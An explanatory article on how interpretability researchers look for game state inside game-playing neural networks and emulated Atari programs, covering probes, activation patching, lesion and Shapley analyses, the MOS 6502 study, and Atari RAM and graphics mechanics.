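# How game-playing networks and emulated game programs represent game state internally

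## What would it mean to find a game's state inside a machine?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained AI system, rather than how well the system performs. Games suit this work because their rules are short and exact, so a researcher can say precisely what the position is at any moment and then look for it among the numbers inside the player. The player is usually an artificial neural network, a very long formula built from simple units, whose constants (the weights) are set by an automatic training procedure. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanism that results. For example, a researcher cannot tell from the score whether a network that plays Pong well keeps track of the ball much as the game program does, or just reacts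 to patterns on the screen that happen to go with good moves.

### State and observation

The game state is the full set of values that, together with the rules and any random draws, fixes what can happen next. In chess that means the pieces on their squares, whose turn it is, and a few facts that the board does not display, such as whether a king has already moved. On the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977 whose games are a common testing ground for game-playing networks, the program keeps such values in RAM, the console's working memory: positions, lives, the score. There are only 128 bytes of it, and Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, take those 128 bytes as a full description of the state. (Strictly, the processor and the video chip hold a few values of their own.)

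The player receives an observation, which may not include the whole state. One frame of Pong shows both paddles and the ball but not the ball's velocity. A ball in mid-screen could be travelling either way, and the correct paddle movement depends on which. Two frames are enough to work out the velocity. Earlier Atari networks took the last four frames as input for this reason, and Hausknecht and Stone could not find a game among the usual 49 whose state was still partly hidden given four frames.

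A single Pong frame lacks the ball's velocity, whereas a list of Othello moves contains everything needed to work out the board, but only by replaying the game. Two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each new disc turns over any enemy discs caught in a straight line between it and another disc of its own colour. If Black opens on d3, the white disc on d4 turns black. If White replies on c3, the same disc turns white again. The move list is then "d3, c3", and d4 does not appear in it even though that square has changed colour twice.

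### Known programs and learned networks

An emulator is software that reproduces a console's hardware so that the original game program can run on it. A researcher can pause an emulated game, read every byte, change one and let the game continue. The researcher can also read the program's instructions. This access provides ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of how a system works, for checking explanations. Neuroscientists have tested their analysis methods on a simulated console processor for this reason.

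Researchers can also read every number in a trained network, but nobody has a list of what the numbers represent. Much of the research uses a known game to study the network. The emulator or the rulebook supplies the correct value of every state variable at every moment, and the researcher looks for those values in the network.

A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. Convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, slide small filters across the picture and compute the same weighted sum at every position, so a filter that responds to a ball does so wherever the ball is. Later layers combine the results into larger patterns. Recurrent networks carry some activations, called the hidden state, from one time step to the next, so earlier observations can affect the present move. Hausknecht and Stone's player passes an 84-by-84-pixel image through three convolutional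 layers and then a recurrent layer. A last layer scores each joystick action by estimating the long-run reward for taking it. Because the player receives one frame at a time, its convolutional layers cannot detect velocity, and any trace of motion must arise in the recurrent layer.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, process sequences, and a list of moves is a sequence. For each position in the list the network keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the sequence, and a small network called an MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it (with minor steps left out), the stream after layer $\ell$ is

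$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ encodes the input. Since the contributions simply add up, a researcher can take one out or swap it and leave the others in place at that point.

### Reading a variable out

A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen variable from a network's activations. The linear probe is the standard form:

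$$\hat{y} = W h + b$$

Here $h$ is the vector of activations at some layer and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted value, such as the height of the ball. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make the error small over many examples with known true values, and the researcher then scores the probe on new examples. When the probe predicts a category, such as whether a square is empty, black or white, a further function turns the outputs into probabilities.

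Restricting the probe to weighted sums matters because a sufficiently powerful probe could learn to replay the game from activations that stored only the Othello move list. Its success would then not show that the network represents the board. Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes for this reason, along with a control in which the same kind of probe is trained on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy on the real variable is little evidence that the network represents that variable.

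Another complication comes from the input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, set out a definition that makes the difficulty plain. Let $s$ be the state of the game, $\alpha$ the function that turns it into an observation, $f_1$ the first part of the network, and $\varphi(s)$ the variables of interest. The network contains a model of those variables if some simple function $g$, in practice the probe, satisfies

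$$g(f_1(\alpha(s))) = \varphi(s)$$

at least approximately. They call the model "learned" only if no equally simple function gets the same answer straight from the observation. Take a black screen on which the ball is one lit pixel. The ball's height is then the sum, over all pixels, of row number times brightness. That is a linear formula, so a linear probe would score perfectly on the raw picture, and the same score inside the network is no evidence that training produced anything. Time can play the same trick. Li and colleagues cite a theorem of Floris Takens, by which (under mild conditions) $2n+1$ successive readings of one quantity suffice to reconstruct a smooth system of $n$ dimensions. A hidden state that did nothing but store recent inputs could therefore pass for a model of the whole system. They also set aside cases where the output itself contains the state: a network trained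 to draw the next board will hardly surprise anyone by having a board inside.

Probing requires the researcher to choose a variable beforehand. Researchers can avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder, a model that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites activations as a sum of a few of them. They interpret the directions afterwards.

### A variable that the network carries and never uses

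Suppose a toy Pong player has just two units. Let $d$ be the ball's height minus the paddle's height, and let $v$ be the ball's horizontal direction, $+1$ towards the paddle and $-1$ away from it. The units output

$$h_1 = d + v, \qquad h_2 = d - v$$

and the final layer adds them. A positive sum moves the paddle up and a negative sum moves it down. Neither unit is a clean record of anything, yet the linear probe $(h_1 - h_2)/2$ returns $v$ exactly.

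Now erase $v$. The usual way is to subtract from the activations their component along the probe's direction $w$:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

With $w = (\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ this leaves $\tilde{h} = (d, d)$, from which no probe of any kind could recover $v$.

| $d$ | $v$ | Activations | Probe's value for $v$ | Sum and move | After erasure | Sum and move after erasure |
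|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | (3, 1) | +1 | 4, up | (2, 2) | 4, up |
| 2 | −1 | (1, 3) | −1 | 4, up | (2, 2) | 4, up |
| −1 | +1 | (0, −2) | +1 | −2, down | (−1, −1) | −2, down |
| −1 | −1 | (−2, 0) | −1 | −2, down | (−1, −1) | −2, down |

The sum is $2d$ before and after the erasure, so the paddle's move stays the same in every position. The probe $(h_1 + h_2)/2$ decodes $d$ just as perfectly, but erasing its direction leaves $(v, -v)$, which always sums to zero, so the paddle stops moving. Only the erasure distinguishes the two probes. Setting the first unit to zero would be a cruder test. It changes the sum in the last row from $-2$ to $0$, so the paddle stays put, and someone who had noticed that this unit varies with $v$ might wrongly conclude that $v$ affects the paddle's movement.

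The gap between decoding and use also appears in real networks, and the best-known demonstrations come from language research. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes recovered a grammatical property such as tense about equally well whether or not the task required it. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues erased properties from the language model BERT and measured how much its word predictions worsened. How well a probe could decode a property did not correlate with how much the predictions depended on it.

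Erasure is less conclusive in a large network than in the toy player. We can see the toy player's whole network, so if erasing $v$ leaves the move unchanged, the player doesn't use $v$ to choose that move. In a large network, as Barez and colleagues point out, a second copy of the information may preserve the behaviour, and imperfect erasure may leave some of the variable behind or damage neighbouring variables.

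### Changing values inside the network

Erasing a direction is an intervention, a deliberate change to an internal value to see how the output changes. An intervention that removes or neutralises a component is called an ablation, or a lesion in neuroscience. The simplest ablation sets the component's activations to zero. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider it slightly more principled to replace them with their average over many inputs, because zero has no special meaning for a unit. Either way, the ablation affects everything the component carries.

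Activation patching is more selective, because the replacement values come from another run of the same network. For a Pong player it would go like this:

1. Choose two short clips that end with the ball in the same place, rising in one and falling in the other, with everything else equal.
2. Run the network on the rising ball and save its activations.
3. Run it on the falling ball, but at one chosen component overwrite the activations with the saved ones.
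4. Check whether the network's choice shifts towards the move it made for the rising ball.
5. Repeat for the other components.

A component that changes the move carries information about what differs between the clips. Components that deal with the paddle's position will not show up, however much the player depends on them, because the paddle is in the same place in both clips.

The result also depends on which run receives the copied activation. Call the run with the behaviour of interest clean and the other corrupted. Suppose the paddle goes up only if one component registers "ball above" and another registers "ball approaching", and that both conditions hold in the clean run and neither holds in the corrupted one. Copying one clean activation into the corrupted run doesn't raise the paddle, because the other condition still fails, but copying one corrupted activation into the clean run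 stops the paddle from going up. If the two components are duplicates and either is enough to raise the paddle, the results reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat clean-into-corrupted patching as a test of what is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and corrupted-into-clean patching as a test of what is necessary to maintain it. They also describe backup components in language models that take over when the main one fails. In one case the backups compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect, which made the main component look less than a third as important as it was. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that different metrics and different ways of corrupting the input can also lead to different interpretations.

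Attribution takes less work than intervention. It gives each input or component a score for how much it contributed to an output. Barez and colleagues warn that attribution maps computed from gradients can highlight inputs the network is insensitive to, so a score is best treated as a hypothesis to test with an intervention.

### Four tests

A claim that a system holds some part of the game's state can mean at least four things:

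1. Decodable: a simple probe recovers the variable from the system's internal values.
2. Used: a change to the internal value alters the output as a change in the variable should.
3. Updated by the game's rule: the system computes the variable's next value from its present one as the program does.
4. Complete: an account in terms of these variables predicts what the system does, including in positions that nobody has tried.

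The toy player shows how a variable can be decodable without affecting play. The same can happen in a conventional program. If the program keeps a second copy of the score only for drawing the digits, that byte of RAM tracks the score perfectly, but overwriting it changes only the display.

Use does not imply the right update. A Pong network could locate the ball afresh in every frame and steer by it. Interventions on the ball's position would then move the paddle, but the network would never compute a new position from an old one. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, complain that many studies stop at this point: they locate a component with a causal effect and leave its operation unspecified. Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions out of their definition, so the update test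 has to come from a fuller idea of a world model, such as the one in *World Models* (2026), a survey that defines it as an internal predictive model of how an environment evolves and how that depends on the agent's actions. If $m_t$ is the stored value at time $t$, $a_t$ the action and $T$ the program's rule, the requirement is

$$m_{t+1} = T(m_t, a_t)$$

Decoded values that obey this equation are weak evidence, because values read correctly off each new screen will obey it too. The stronger test is to replace $m_t$ with a false value and check whether the next value follows from it. The test should also cover the cases where the rule branches. A network that adds velocity to position will match Pong perfectly in mid-screen but go wrong at the wall if it has no equivalent of the bounce. A system that applies such a rule several times before it moves is doing look-ahead, meaning it computes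 future positions or moves in order to choose the current one.

Even a correctly updated variable may explain only part of the play. A network could track the ball perfectly while the opponent's position, or some quirk of its training, determines a third of its moves. Li and colleagues call a model causally complete when its value alone determines the output, and they expect this to be achievable mainly for small synthetic tasks. They cite an Othello network that represents the board but still relies on brittle shortcuts. One way to measure completeness is to replace everything outside the proposed mechanism with reference values and see what fraction of the original performance remains. According to Barez and colleagues, the mechanisms that researchers isolate typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues set a higher standard. They consider a network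 understood when knowing its mechanisms lets someone predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal with it.

Passing only the prediction test would not be enough either. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that correctly predicts every next position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. It would be odd to say that this program has a model of the game.

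## Can standard analysis methods explain a game console's processor?

Engineers understand the processor of an old game console completely, so researchers can use it to test the methods they apply to brains and networks. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) did this with the MOS 6502, and the Atari 2600 runs on an almost identical chip.

The idea comes from a humorous essay about biology, *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002), which imagines biologists trying to understand a radio with the methods of their own field. They sort the parts by appearance, break some to see which ones stop the sound, and shoot identical radios with metal particles to match damage to symptoms. According to a blog summary, *can biologist fix radio* (2010), this approach fails for tunable components, and biology needs a better, quantitative language for describing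 its systems. A radio may be silent because a dial is set wrong, in which case there is no broken part to find. Lazebnik's own criterion for understanding the radio was being able to fix it.

### The chip and a satisfactory explanation of it

The Visual6502 team used hot sulphuric acid to strip the packaging from several chips, photographed the silicon through a microscope and reconstructed the circuit. It has 3,510 transistors that act as switches. The voltage at one terminal of a transistor, the gate, determines whether current can flow between the other two. A simulator based on this circuit computes the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, and is accurate enough to run commercial games. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulator for ten seconds each, and treated the games as if they were three behaviours of one animal.

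Jonas and Kording also described beforehand what a good explanation would look like. The processor reads an instruction from memory and decodes it. The decoded instruction switches on other parts of the chip, such as the arithmetic unit, which might add the contents of two registers (small stores that hold one byte each). The result goes to a register or back to memory, and the cycle starts again. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which consist of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Most students of electrical engineering learn this hierarchy, and most of it can be explained without mentioning transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether any standard method would lead a researcher towards this explanation.

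### Wiring and lesions

The first method uses only the wiring diagram. In *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), Jonas and Kording developed a statistical model that sorts the elements of a network into types, such that the chance of a connection between two elements depends on their types and the distance between them. They later applied it to the part of the chip that contains three registers, X, Y and S. One of the types it found consists of clocked transistors, which hold a value from one tick of the clock to the next. Two types mostly act as inverters, which turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, and another controls the traffic between the registers and a shared data line.

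This is a real discovery because it points to places where state can be stored. But Jonas and Kording needed the original schematics to determine what each type did. A wiring diagram contains no values, so this analysis can't pass even the first of the four tests, which requires a variable to be decodable.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" tested lesions by forcing one transistor at a time permanently on and restarting each game. It counted a lesion as harmful if the console never drew the game's first frame.

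| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two of the three | 200 |
| Only one | 186 |

The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors on the chip. The 186 transistors in the last row implement simple functions such as addition and are not specific to any game. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might still conclude that one of them is a Donkey Kong transistor, a finding Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading".

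A general-purpose part of the processor can appear to matter to only one game. For example, a circuit that adds two one-bit numbers outputs a sum bit and a carry bit, and the carry is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If one of three games happens to add 1 and 1 in this circuit before its first frame and the other two do not, a fault that holds the carry at 0 will stop that game and leave the others running. Any other game that added 1 and 1 there would be at risk too, so the part's apparent specificity depends on which games were tested.

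Lesions show that the chip needs a part to start a game, which partly meets the second test, that the system uses the variable. But the only outcome is whether the game starts, and that isn't enough to tell whether changing a variable would alter the game as it should.

### Reading the activity

Jonas and Kording next recorded the transistors' activity. They treated each switch from off to on as a "spike", the brief electrical pulse neurons use to signal, so they could apply methods designed for neurons.

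Neuroscientists often plot a neuron's firing rate against some property of the stimulus and call the result a tuning curve. Jonas and Kording did the same for the chip's transistors, using the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel in Space Invaders. A few transistors were strongly tuned, some with a single preferred brightness and others with more complicated curves. Jonas and Kording show five of them and know from the chip's design that none of the five deals directly with pixel brightness. They suspect that the tuning reflects differences between stages of the game. These transistors therefore carry some information about brightness, which is weak evidence that it can be decoded from them, but the chip doesn't use them to set it. The toy Pong player that tracked the ball's direction without acting on it also carried information it didn't use.

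The correlation analysis covered 64 transistors over the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. Most pairs had little or no correlation, but the group as a whole was strongly coordinated. Shuffling the records drastically changed the number of transistors that switched together, which would not have happened if each transistor switched independently. Neural recordings show the same combination of weak pairwise correlation and strong group coordination, and neuroscientists often take it as a clue to how neurons interact. The chip produces it even though its elements interact in a very simple way. These statistics meet none of the four tests because they don't concern the value of any variable.

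Jonas and Kording also averaged the switching over patches of the chip while it ran Donkey Kong, because brain scanners and many electrodes measure the summed activity of a region. Each patch had its own rhythms, and the power at different frequencies roughly followed a power law. Some neuroscientists regard this as a sign that a system has organised itself to sit near a critical point, but that interpretation is hard to defend here because a small team of engineers laid out the chip. The rhythms are by-products of the computation and reveal little about what the chip is computing.

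Granger causality is more ambitious, because it tries to find out which region influences which from recordings alone. It compares two predictions of a signal $Y$, one from its own past and one that also uses the past of another signal $X$:

$$Y_t = \sum_{k=1}^{p} a_k Y_{t-k} + e_t$$

$$Y_t = \sum_{k=1}^{p} a'_k Y_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{p} b_k X_{t-k} + e'_t$$

If the second prediction has smaller errors, $X$ "Granger-causes" $Y$. The conditional version, which Jonas and Kording used with $p = 20$, also accounts for the other recorded regions. But $X$ can help predict $Y$ without affecting it. This happens, for example, if an unrecorded part of the chip sends a signal that reaches $X$ one step before it reaches $Y$.

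The method identified some connections correctly from the regional averages. It found that the decoders affect the status bits (single-bit flags about recent results) and that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that receives the results of arithmetic. But in Donkey Kong it also reported communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Even a perfect map of this kind would show only that one region affects another, not what the regions store, so this method doesn't meet any of the four tests either.

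The last method, non-negative matrix factorisation, came closest to finding a variable. Arrange the recordings in a table $X$ with a row for each of the 3,510 transistors and a column for each time step. The method looks for two smaller tables with no negative entries whose product approximates it:

$$X \approx WH$$

Each column of $W$ describes a group of transistors, and the matching row of $H$ gives the group's activity over time. (Sparse autoencoders do something similar with a much larger dictionary.) Jonas and Kording chose six groups because that number gave the most interpretable results in Space Invaders, and they compared each group's activity with 25 known signals in the chip. One group closely followed the clock signal, another followed the second clock signal, which runs in opposite phase, and a third followed the line that switches between reading and writing memory.

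These signals can therefore be decoded, although the paper shows the clearest matches from 150 possible comparisons between six groups and 25 signals. We know from the engineers that the chip uses its clock. The factorisation doesn't show this, because it would have looked the same if the clock group had been a copy of the clock signal that the chip didn't use. The clock also isn't part of the state of Space Invaders, since any program on this chip would produce a clock signal.

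### Why the games themselves stayed out of sight

Nobody in this study tried to read out the number of lives or the position of an alien. That would have been difficult, because the Atari's RAM is on a separate chip, and the processor holds a game variable in a register only while working on it, then reuses the register. All three games also run on the same transistors, and the program in the cartridge determines which game is played. Transistors are a sensible level at which to look for an adder but probably the wrong one for a game, and the study's negative results provide little evidence about whether a researcher could find game state at a better level.

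Jonas and Kording also worked under narrow conditions, simulating only the start-up of each game. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow (about a thousand processor cycles per second, compared with over a million on the real console) and the hardware for joystick input had not yet been reconstructed. They also ran no test programs of their own, reasoning that neuroscientists cannot load a program into an animal.

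That last restriction greatly limited what they could learn. If a program only added 1 to register X, over and over, the lowest bit of X would change at every addition, the next bit at every second addition, the next at every fourth, and so on. A researcher who understood binary numbers could find the register and put its bits in order from their rates of change. Jonas and Kording say that lesions would have been far more informative if they had controlled which code the chip was running. Researchers who study game-playing networks are in a better position, since they can feed the network any screen or move list.

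*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) attributes the failure to a lack of theory, since the data were complete but the analysis started without any idea of which structures perform which computations. Jonas and Kording partly agree, saying that they could have looked for adders if they had known that processors contain them.

In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski calls the comparison between a processor and a brain "provocative, but misleading". A brain has a great deal of redundancy and may respond differently to the same situation on two occasions, whereas a processor is built to respond identically every time. Jonas and Kording concede the differences and warn against generalising from chips to brains, but they point out that several of the differences should have made the chip easier to analyse. The chip is deterministic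 and has one kind of transistor, and researchers can record or change anything in the simulation.

*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* raises an objection that applies directly to neural networks. Engineers designed the layers of a computer to be independent, so that people working on transistors hardly had to think about video games. We should therefore expect single transistors to have little to do with what is on the screen. Training, by contrast, gradually adjusts all of a network's weights to improve its performance on the task. The essay speculates that this ties the network's internal units more closely to things in the environment. That would explain why researchers find more interpretable units in networks than Jonas and Kording found in the chip.

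The guess is plausible, and it gives a reason to expect more decodable variables in a trained player than in a processor. But a unit's tuning to a variable still doesn't show that the network uses that variable. In BERT, which is also a trained network, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a property could be decoded and how much the model used it.

Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, try to make Lazebnik's criterion exact. They model a system as connected nodes, each of which updates a stored value at every time step. One intervention changes the function that one node computes at one time step. Someone who claims to have reverse-engineered the system must supply a short procedure that takes a desired change in the system's behaviour and returns the smallest set of interventions that produces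 it. The procedure must be short to rule out storing a complete simulation and trying every combination of interventions, and the set must be small to rule out replacing the whole system with one that behaves as desired.

For Space Invaders, one might want to make the game start with an extra life without changing anything else. Jonas and Kording's lesion map would not help with that. Gurushankar and Grover also prove, under certain assumptions, that no algorithm can meet their standard for every possible system. This doesn't rule out a solution for a particular chip or network, and they work through several simple systems that do allow one.

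### Learning to infer causes from known ones

Granger causality did poorly on the chip, but it is a general-purpose method that relies on assumptions about how causes appear in data. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) asked whether a neural network could learn how causes appear in this chip's data.

They first needed examples with known answers. The wiring diagram was not enough, because it records which transistors are connected but not which one drives the other. So they perturbed transistors in the simulator and watched what changed. Their unit of time is half a clock cycle, which they divided into 30 steps. They recorded 320 periods of 128 half-cycles each. Halfway through every period they perturbed each transistor separately (after discarding those whose behaviour duplicated another's) and recorded the others for one half-cycle.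 The effect of transistor $i$ on transistor $j$ is the average absolute difference between $j$'s activity with and without the perturbation:

$$\mathrm{TCE}_{ij} = \mathrm{E}\left[\,\lvert x_j^{(i\ \mathrm{perturbed})} - x_j \rvert\,\right]$$

If this value is above zero, $i$ counts as a cause of $j$. The short window excludes most indirect effects, which spread through the chip and eventually return to where they started.

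Unlike the earlier lesions, these perturbations show that a component's causal role can depend on when it is perturbed, which a single label such as "needed for Pitfall" does not capture. When Wang and Kording perturbed transistor 452 at half-cycle 960, it affected many others, but at half-cycles 704 and 832 it affected few, if any. They suspect that the difference is partly due to the graphics chip, which exchanges signals with the processor and which they did not record. Transistor 134, perturbed at half-cycle 960, affected none of the transistors it is wired to.

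Wang and Kording then trained a transformer on pairs of transistor recordings from Donkey Kong. Given the undisturbed activity of two transistors over one period, it predicted the probability that the first causally affects the second. They used the perturbation results only as the correct answers. They trained on transistors from the first half of the chip's numbering and tested on those from the second half, in periods held out of training.

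Scoring this task takes some care because causal pairs are rare, with only about 300 among 36,000 in the first period. A method that detected 90 per cent of them and raised a false alarm for 10 per cent of the other pairs would produce 270 hits and 3,570 false alarms, so only 7 per cent of the pairs it picked out would be causal. A common score called AUROC, the chance that a random causal pair ranks above a random non-causal one, can still be high for such a method. In Donkey Kong, simple correlation had an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.97 for the transformer. Average precision is stricter. It measures the share of top-ranked pairs that are causal, averaged over longer and longer lists, and with causes this rare a random ranking would score about 0.01.

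| Average precision (mean of five test periods) | Donkey Kong | Pitfall | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Mutual information | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| VAR-LiNGAM | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Granger causality | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Trained transformer | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

Mutual information measures how much knowing one signal reduces uncertainty about another, including through nonlinear relationships. VAR-LiNGAM is a time-series method that uses random variation that doesn't follow a bell curve. Wang and Kording's text gives these older methods a score of about 0.2, which is more favorable than the averages they report.

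The transformer does about four times as well as the best of the others, and it was not trained on Pitfall or Space Invaders. This transfer is less remarkable than it sounds, because all three games run on the same chip and the perturbations had similar effects in each. A method that has learned how these transistors influence one another should work whichever game is running. Some test transistors may well also have near-copies in the training half, which would make the test easier, because the chip repeats much of its circuitry for each of the eight bits in a byte.

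Wang and Kording checked for one kind of shortcut. They shifted the recordings so that the effect came before its cause, and in their examples the transformer's confidence dropped sharply, as it should. Strong noise in the recordings made the results considerably worse, and training on only one period reduced average precision to about 0.25.

So Granger causality failed in the original study partly because its assumptions did not hold, and better inference from recordings is possible. But the transformer needed hundreds of rounds of perturbation on a system whose every element the experimenters could control, and neuroscientists have no comparable data for brains. The result is also still a list of which transistor affects which. Even with a perfect list, a researcher would have to work out that a certain group of transistors forms an adder and, at a much higher level of description, that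 the number in a register is a player's remaining lives.

### Removing components in combination

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) suspected that the weakness of the lesion experiments came from removing one element at a time. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, they tested this on a network small enough to examine completely.

The network plays Space Invaders. A separate network compresses each screen to six numbers, and the playing network receives the numbers for two successive frames, which together show the direction of the laser beams. The playing network has 12 input neurons, six output neurons (one for each action) and one other neuron, with 51 connections among them. An evolutionary algorithm chose the connections and their strengths. The network plays weakly, averaging 337 points compared with 148 for random actions and 1,652 for a human. But it has learned something,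 because it loses most of its advantage over random actions when noise replaces its input or its connection strengths are shuffled.

In the single-lesion tests, the most damaging connection to cut was the one from output neuron 0 back to itself. Puzzlingly, silencing neuron 0 altogether, which cuts all 11 of its connections including that loop, did no harm.

To deal with such cases Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work fairly among the participants. Start with everything removed and put the components back one at a time, in some order. Credit each component with the change in score when it returns. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

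$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{R} \left[ v(S_i(R) \cup \{i\}) - v(S_i(R)) \right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of components, $R$ is an order for restoring them, $S_i(R)$ is the set of components restored before $i$, and $v$ is the score with a given set in place.

If two components, A and B, do the same job, the player scores 100 with either or both and 0 with neither. Removing only one doesn't change the score, so single lesions would make both look useless. When both are removed and then restored one at a time, the first adds 100 points and the second adds 0. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each component a Shapley value of 50, and the two values sum to the full score of 100.

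Now consider a pair that resembles the one in the Space Invaders network. Let L be the loop on neuron 0 and let D be the connection from input neuron −4 that drives neuron 0. The scores here are invented round numbers:

| Connections in place | Score |
|---|---|
| L and D | 300 |
| L only | 300 |
| D only | 100 |
| Neither | 300 |

Cutting L alone lowers the score from 300 to 100, and cutting D alone changes nothing. Cutting both also changes nothing, so cutting D undoes the damage from cutting L. To calculate the Shapley value of L, we average its credit when it is restored first, $300 - 300 = 0$, and when it is restored second, $300 - 100 = 200$, which gives $+100$. For D, the credits are $100 - 300 = -200$ and $300 - 300 = 0$, which average to $-100$. D has a negative value because it lowers the score when L is missing, which no single lesion could have revealed.

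Fakhar and Hilgetag found this pattern in the real network. With 19 neurons or 51 connections there are far too many orders to try, so they sampled 1,000 at random. Neuron 0 now ranked as the most important neuron, its loop had a high positive value, and the connection from −4 had a large negative one. They also measured how much the joint contribution of each pair of connections differed from the sum of their separate contributions. The loop and the connection from −4 had by far the strongest interaction.

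Neuron 0 stands for the action "do nothing". Input −4 excites it, and the loop inhibits it. Without the loop, neuron 0 becomes overactive and overrides the neurons for the other actions, so the player stands idle and gets shot. Cutting the connection from −4 as well removes the excess excitation, and the player performs normally again. Neuroscientists have known of similar paradoxical effects since the 1960s, when a second lesion in cats restored visual behaviour that a first had disrupted. In this network, evolution had added a loop to cancel a harmful input, although it could have deleted the input instead.

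They also measured how much each single lesion disturbed the correlations between neurons across the network. The lesions that disturbed them most also lowered the score most, so the two measures seemed to support each other, but neither agreed with the Shapley values. Two methods that both remove one element at a time can miss the same effects, so their agreement may not confirm either one.

Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions give biased results, which seems a little too strong. Cutting the connection from −4 in the intact network makes no difference, and the single-lesion result is correct about that. The Shapley value measures something different, because it averages over thousands of already damaged networks, most of which nobody would ever run. Neither number explains how the network plays. At least for this pair, the explanation came from following the activity of a few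 neurons and seeing why the player froze. The Shapley values helped identify which neurons to follow.

That explanation meets part of the second test, since it shows which connections keep the player from freezing and how changing them alters the chosen action. But input −4 is one of the compressed numbers, and Fakhar and Hilgetag do not identify what it represents on the screen. It could relate to the aliens, the laser beams or both, so their account does not show what information about the game the player is using.

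## Where does an Atari program keep its state, and can its data flow be traced?

An Atari game keeps its variables in RAM most of the time, where anyone with an emulator can read them. Jonas and Kording looked for structure in the processor instead.

### The console's parts

A cartridge's read-only memory (ROM) holds the program's instructions and fixed data, such as the shapes of the characters. The processor can reach only a small range of addresses, so programs on larger cartridges switch between pages of ROM. ROM doesn't change during play, so the game's state has to be elsewhere. Most of it is in the 128 bytes of RAM, on a chip that also contains a timer and the joystick port. Atari's guide for programmers, which AtariAge (1993) reproduces, gives these bytes the hexadecimal addresses 80 to FF. Variables normally start at the bottom of this range, and the stack, where the processor puts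 temporary values, grows down from the top, so the two can collide.

The Atari's graphics chip, the Television Interface Adaptor (TIA), holds the data for one line of the picture. The Atari has no frame buffer, the block of memory where many computers keep the whole picture, so the program has to update the TIA's data in time for each new line. The processor runs for 76 cycles per line. A frame has 262 lines, of which 192 show the picture. The program typically uses the other 70 lines, or 5,320 cycles, to read the joystick, move the objects and update the score.

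The TIA can draw a background, a coarse playfield for walls and clouds, and five movable objects: two sprites (shapes eight dots wide), two missiles and a ball. It has no register for an object's vertical position, so the program sends a sprite's shape when the television's beam reaches the lines where the sprite should appear, and sends zeros on all other lines.

### One press of the joystick

Suppose a game keeps a sprite's horizontal position in the byte at address 90, and the byte contains 64. (The address and the numbers are invented, but the registers are real.) The player pushes the joystick to the right:

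1. The switch in the joystick turns bit 7 of the input port, at address 280, from 1 to 0.
2. During the 70 spare lines the program reads the port, finds the 0 and adds 1 to the byte at address 90, which now contains 65.
3. The program writes to a register named RESP0, and the TIA places the sprite wherever the beam is at that instant. The written value has no effect. Only the timing counts, and according to the guide the program can time the write only to steps of 15 pixels. Here it hits pixel 60.
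4. The program stores a correction in another register, HMP0, which can shift the sprite by up to 8 pixels to the right or 7 to the left. The correction was 4 to the right before the press and is now 5. A write to a third register, HMOVE, applies it.
5. On each line that the sprite occupies, the program copies one byte of its shape from ROM to the TIA. The TIA goes through the eight bits from left to right and shows the sprite's colour for every 1.

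If the byte had gone from 68 to 69, the program would have needed to write to RESP0 one step later, at pixel 75, and then correct the position by 6 pixels to the left. Adding 1 to a byte in RAM can therefore affect both when an instruction runs and which number it handles.

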